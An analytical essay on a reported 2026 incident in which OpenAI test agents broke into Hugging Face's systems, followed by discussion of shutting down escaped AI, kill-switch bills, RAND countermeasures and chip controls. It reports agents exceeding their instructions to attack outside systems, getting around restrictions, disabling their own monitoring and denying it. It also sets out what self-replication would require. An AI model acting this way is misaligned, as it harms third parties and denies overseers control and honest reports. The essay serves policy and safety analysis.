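The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a co-author of "The Off-Switch Game", has called what happened a "loss of control". Others see it as the result of badly configured tests of systems that people had told to attack. OpenAI had set hacking tasks, turned off safeguards, included tasks that nobody could solve and connected supposedly isolated agents to the same service. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) likewise stresses gaps in monitoring and governance. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", as Fortune (2026) reported in July.

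The configuration explains how the agents got the opportunity much better than why they took it. Their instructions named one flaw in one program, and many agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. The spreadsheet agent had no instruction to attack anything.

OpenAI argues that its ordinary safeguards would have made a large difference. In its preliminary experiments, agents were less than a hundredth as likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. At that rate, about seven agents might have joined the July attack instead of 700. Those seven might never have found one another, but one agent's discovery was enough to bring hundreds into the attack.

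On the other hand, OpenAI didn't know about the attack, whereas "loss of control" could suggest that it tried to stop the attack and failed. The closest it came to a failed attempt was in early July, when it rebuilt the shared service and agents got around the new restrictions. On 20 July, once it understood more, its staff disabled the message boards and removed the agents' administrator accounts within hours. They had shut down nearly all work with the research model's family by 23 July, and found one remaining version on 29 July. The agents had controlled other people's computers but were running on OpenAI's, so the company could stop them there.

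"Loss of control" therefore seems the right term for the period before 20 July, when the agents acted outside anyone's authority and the people responsible didn't know enough to stop them. The case doesn't show that the agents would have resisted a determined shutdown.

The attack also doesn't show an intelligence explosion, or anything close to one. The agents became more effective by sharing discoveries and dividing up the work. None of them rewrote itself to become more capable, and the models they ran on stayed the same throughout. OpenAI's training had strengthened the habits that led to the attack. Containment failed without any self-improvement, though a system that did improve itself during a test would be harder to contain.

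### Pauses and new safeguards

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. Another agent escaped during a training session on 20 September, and on 25 September the company announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. According to Infobae, California alleges that this pause lasted only five days and that work had resumed by 1 October.

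OpenAI now also requires high-risk agents in its tests to run inside virtual machines with two separate layers of network restrictions, and it is isolating or replacing the shared services they can reach. These changes follow the advice of Babcock and colleagues to use several different kinds of barriers.

The larger change may be that OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity after an alert unless they can show it was a false alarm. Automated monitors read the models' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false. In June, on-call staff let the test continue while its significance was still unclear. OpenAI says the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

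An hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents needed many hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems. A faster attack would leave less time, so OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. But the plan depends on the monitors. In October the company disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one then denied it, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports.

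Outside organisations will be able to check some of this. Inc. Russia describes a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce access to OpenAI's experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for signs of sabotage, including attempts to hide bad behaviour. It can examine only the models and training periods that OpenAI has agreed to in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

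## Could a system that has spread over networks be switched off?

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they were still running on its own computers. If they had copied their model to other people's machines and kept it running there, as P-1 does in Ryan's novel, no single owner could have shut down every copy. Whether people could shut them all down would depend on how many copies there were, who controlled the machines and whether anyone could find them.

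### What a model needs in order to spread

A language model consists mainly of its parameters, also called weights. To run somewhere else, an agent would have to obtain a copy of the weights, move it, find computers with suitable chips, pay for them or break into them, and avoid detection while it ran.

A large model is harder to copy and run elsewhere. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, so a copy fills 1,000 gigabytes. Sending the copy over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours. If the laboratory limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, it would take nine days, and somebody might notice in that time. The copy would then need about 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

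Home computers would be a poor substitute. If each graphics card had 24 gigabytes of memory, the model would need 42 cards, and every piece of text it produced would have to pass through all of them in turn. If each of the 42 steps took a twentieth of a second, a reply of 1,000 pieces would take about 35 minutes.

The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on the separate tasks that self-replication involves, and reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that success rates rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. The institute cautions that the tests are simplified, and that a model in the real world would have to complete many such tasks in a row undetected. A model with a 60 per cent chance at each of five tasks would complete all five about 8 per cent of the time. But that is not very reassuring if thousands of agents can try, and the models tested are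 older than the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

In METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes considered what might happen after an AI escaped. They imagined agents that earned money, partly by crime, and used it to get more chips. They found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication, and thought competent agents could hide much of their computing from the authorities by scattering it.

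It is doubtful whether a very capable model could hide. The arithmetic above suggests that it would need equipment that somebody owns, powers and pays for, and the owner has reason to check who is using it. But 13 chips are a tiny part of a large data centre, and a copy that paid its bills might look like any other customer. A smaller model would be easier to hide but less capable, at least until developers learned to fit the same ability into fewer weights. The 2024 analysis therefore seems right that small groups of copies could go unnoticed, but it is much less clear that a large population of the best models could.

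Shutting down such a population would be more like controlling an epidemic than flipping a switch. Suppose there are 20,000 copies, their number doubles every week, and people remove a fixed share of them at the end of each week.

| Share removed each week | Weekly change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% more | About 124,000 copies after ten weeks |
| 50% | None | 20,000 copies indefinitely |
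| 60% | 20% fewer | About one copy left after 44 weeks |
| 80% | 60% fewer | About one copy left after 11 weeks |

People therefore have to remove copies faster than new ones appear, but they don't have to find every copy at once. The table understates how hard it would be to remove the last copies, since they would probably be the best hidden. It also overstates growth, because the copies would eventually run short of usable chips.

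### Switching off one data centre

If all the copies are in one building, the staff can disconnect the network cables or cut the power. Disconnecting the network prevents further copying and leaves the machines running for investigators to examine. Cutting the power is more certain, but data centres have batteries and generators, which the staff must turn off too.

A shutdown would mainly harm the building's other users. A cloud company might be running a hospital's records and a bank's payments at the same site. If the company can move that work elsewhere first, it avoids the choice Leinster's technicians faced over a network people couldn't do without.

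*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, does not analyse local measures like these. But it says that where people can identify specific targets, cutting the power to a cluster of data centres, or even a region, would probably work better than any global measure.

### Requiring companies to have a switch

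A company that runs a model in many data centres needs a way to stop it in all of them. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make this a legal duty. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The details below follow the text published by Lieu's office, dated 13 July.

The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that offers others such a system, or a product that includes one, and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to revise these definitions every year.

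Covered companies would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off all its users or particular accounts, and shut it down. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

- Somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its makers or operators did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
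- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- People lose control of it, for example because it pursues a goal they did not intend or gains access to its own weights without permission.

The Secretary could order a response in proportion to the incident, up to a shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

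The Secretary would also have to consider milder requirements, such as being able to slow a system down, disable one of its abilities or move the work that depends on it to an earlier version. This is one of the more useful parts of the bill, because officials will be less reluctant to stop a system if they have something to replace it with.

Ordinary violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay even the larger fine and have money left over. But the Attorney General could ask a court to force it to comply.

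The bill's biggest gap is that it counts only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not cover the best-known case of the problem it addresses.

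The exclusion is sensible because laboratories deliberately tempt models to sabotage shutdowns, and nobody would benefit from an official report each time one did. A lawyer could argue that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of a test, especially since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment". But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and it might still not cover an unreleased model, because nobody outside the company can use it. Congress could fix most of these problems by excluding only behaviour that stays within the test.

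A company's switch also works only on machines the company controls. If somebody steals the weights or the company publishes them, the company can't turn off copies running elsewhere. An order under the bill would require the company to preserve the weights, which investigators need, so everything required to restart the system would remain after a shutdown.

John Kennedy, a Republican senator, has proposed a rival bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would also require sellers of advanced models to have a switch, but would let the companies decide whether to use it. In September 2026 he asked the Senate for unanimous consent to speed the bill through, which any one senator can refuse. Anews reports that Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected that the requirement was so open-ended that it could cover search engines and software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee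 to study superintelligence instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

Lieu's thresholds address part of Paul's objection, since most medical software will never earn $500 million a year, but a large firm that built its product on somebody else's model could still qualify.

The two bills also differ on who should control the switch. Kennedy fears giving any government a switch, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). His approach would avoid political misuse, but it would leave the decision to the company that would lose money from a shutdown. The same report says that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports switches under human control, while its co-founder Bill Gates calls a switch "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring. Gates has a good point, since a switch is no help until someone knows there is a reason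 to use it.

Neither bill has become law. On 26 November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who will join the Democratic leadership in January, wanted Congress to pass it before its term ended on 3 January 2027. Paul's objection blocked only Kennedy's shortcut, so the Senate could still consider Kennedy's bill through the usual process. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that even before the objection, senators did not expect the bill to move.

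### Switching off the world's computers

Vermeer considers a much worse case, in which a rogue AI is spreading around the world and threatens humanity or the American government with imminent catastrophe. He assumes that it can act on physical machinery and keep running without human maintenance. He looks at three measures the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

A nuclear warhead that explodes in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse is about 50,000 volts per metre, which could put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. A bigger warhead would not make it much stronger.

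Buildings weaken the pulse. Metal siding without windows would reduce it about tenfold, to 5,000 volts per metre inside. Large computing facilities may be among the better-shielded buildings, while the long wires of the electricity grid are especially vulnerable. The attack could therefore do more harm to the people fighting the AI than to the AI, unless the loss of power stopped the AI.

The attack would also take many warheads. Each one's pulse exceeds three-quarters of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out in time, because the atmosphere must recover before another pulse can work. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like the start of a nuclear war and might retaliate. Vermeer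 thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success could be met at once, particularly for a worldwide attack.

**Shutting down the internet.** This would aim to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. In the epidemic table, it would reduce the weekly doubling without removing any of the copies that already existed. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

| Target | Why it might work | Why it might fail |
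|---|---|---|
| The system by which networks tell each other where to send data | The largest network providers carry traffic for almost everyone else | Many are outside the United States, and the AI might find routes through smaller networks |
| The directory that translates website names into numerical addresses | Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine are based in the United States | Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and the AI could use numerical addresses directly |
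| Cables and the buildings where networks connect | Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic | There are over 1,000 exchanges, as well as private cables and satellites |

The directory is probably the easiest of these to shut down, but the AI needs it least, because it exists mainly for people's convenience. Physical disconnection would be harder for the AI to get around, but Vermeer thinks it couldn't be completed soon enough to help.

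All three would disrupt banking, public safety and the control of power and water. People would also have to organise the search for surviving copies without the internet. Vermeer concludes that a shutdown could at best contain the AI, and that something else would have to eradicate it.

One proposal, which Vermeer credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, is to release "digital vermin", programs that would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would instead look for copies of the AI and delete them, as Burgess's second program was supposed to do to P-1.

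The vermin would have to adapt quickly enough to survive against a capable AI. Their makers would want a way to remove them afterwards, but the AI might find it and use it first. The hunter may need as much independence as the AI it is chasing, and people could then lose control of both, but if its makers restrict it, it may be too weak to win.

Governments could give the hunter whole data centres to run on, an important advantage over a rogue AI that had to find computing power wherever it could. Nobody has built a hunter that could do the job, and Vermeer calls this kind of tool highly speculative, though he finds it more promising than the other two measures.

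He suggests using the hunting programs first, then the internet shutdown, and the pulse only as a last resort. The order matters because the hunting programs need connections to reach their targets, so an early shutdown would protect the AI from them. A pulse might also destroy the data centres they were using.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. That conclusion depends on which measures he chose to examine and how capable he assumes the AI to be. A system that still needed people to repair its machines and supply its electricity would be much easier to shut down. He also says that governments that had planned together beforehand would have other options, including coordinated local responses that did less damage.

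### A rehearsal for officials

RAND has tested how people might make such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 places across the four groups, 17 went to current or former government officials and the rest to analysts.

The exercise starts with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the advisers learn that uncontrolled AI agents with unknown motives carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

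During the first part, participants disagreed about how to respond because they disagreed about who was responsible. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's immediate help to lock down networks. It would be very hard to mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it, so a wrong guess in the first week could ruin the response needed a week later.

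A real government might have trouble avoiding that mistake. OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face, even though it had their records. Investigators without such records would probably take longer, and a capable AI might leave evidence that pointed to someone else.

Participants found some measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They wanted to strengthen the defences of essential services and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare ways to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, backup systems for essential services, and a detailed plan written before the crisis. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second part of the story.

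The designers of the exercise decided in advance that the AI would spread this far, so the pessimism is not evidence that one could. The results are better evidence of how unprepared the participants felt. They are still useful because the same confusion over blame could arise after a much smaller attack.

### Controlling the chips in advance

If removing a widespread AI is difficult, governments could try to keep it from getting enough chips to spread. Advanced chips are easier to control than a model's weights, which are easy to copy and hard to count. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and large numbers of them use enough electricity to be noticed.

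In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments should treat advanced chips somewhat as they treat materials for nuclear weapons, by recording where each one goes and preventing smuggling. Chips could also contain features that confirm their location or stop them from working without authorisation.

They combine this with a form of deterrence called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one country seemed about to gain control of the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Knowing this, each country would have a reason not to try.

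The threat works only if rivals can see what is happening in time. A nuclear missile silo is easy to recognize, but outsiders would see little of an intelligence explosion that needed only better software. If a government waited for certainty, it might act too late, but acting sooner could mean bombing a harmless project and starting a war. Deterrence also wouldn't stop an AI that had already escaped. Keeping track of chips seems more useful against that danger than threatening rivals.

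In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), researchers at MIRI draft a treaty to halt the most dangerous AI development. The United States and China would lead it. Countries would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into registered facilities that inspectors could monitor, and ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ calculations.

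The two limits fit together well because somebody with an unregistered cluster just under the registration limit couldn't train a forbidden model on it quickly. At a realistic rate of about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for each chip, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations.

The treaty would work better at preventing new models than at denying hardware to every copy of an existing one. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for the trillion-weight model described earlier. But the treaty would make a large population of copies much harder to sustain, and it would put most of the world's powerful chips in known buildings, where inspectors could cut the power.

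Better algorithms would gradually weaken a fixed limit. If their efficiency kept tripling every year, 10²⁴ calculations would achieve after five years what once took 243 times as many. The MIRI draft therefore restricts some AI research too. That makes the halt last longer but far more intrusive, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can tell what a researcher is thinking about.

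The most common objection to any halt is that it would be hard to enforce. Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman, said in October 2026 that a global pause would be difficult to enforce and could leave the United States behind China, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Under the treaty, China would also have to stop and accept inspections, but it is reasonable to doubt whether either country would agree to that and believe the other.

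Existing chip controls give some idea of the difficulty. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major customer of Nvidia, helped to supply restricted chips to China. But imperfect controls can still be useful here. A few thousand smuggled chips could support a dangerous project or some hidden copies, but far fewer copies could run than if anyone could buy chips freely.

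The other main objection is that control over chips would give a few governments and companies too much power. Anyone who could disable chips remotely could threaten another country's hospitals and banks, including a hacker or rogue AI that took over the mechanism. Governments might also forbid everyone else's research while secretly continuing their own. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose trying to keep AI in a few hands because that concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse.

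A treaty could reduce this danger by requiring approval from several countries before anyone disabled a chip, much as Guillotine requires several administrators to agree before loosening a model's restrictions. This would make abuse harder, but it would also slow an emergency shutdown, and an AI that was doubling every week would benefit from the delay.

American politicians have shown more interest in controlling chips than in stopping development. At the event where Guthrie spoke, Lieu agreed with him that slowing AI down was not an option. By the end of November, members of both parties in Congress were trying to add stricter chip export controls to the annual defence bill.
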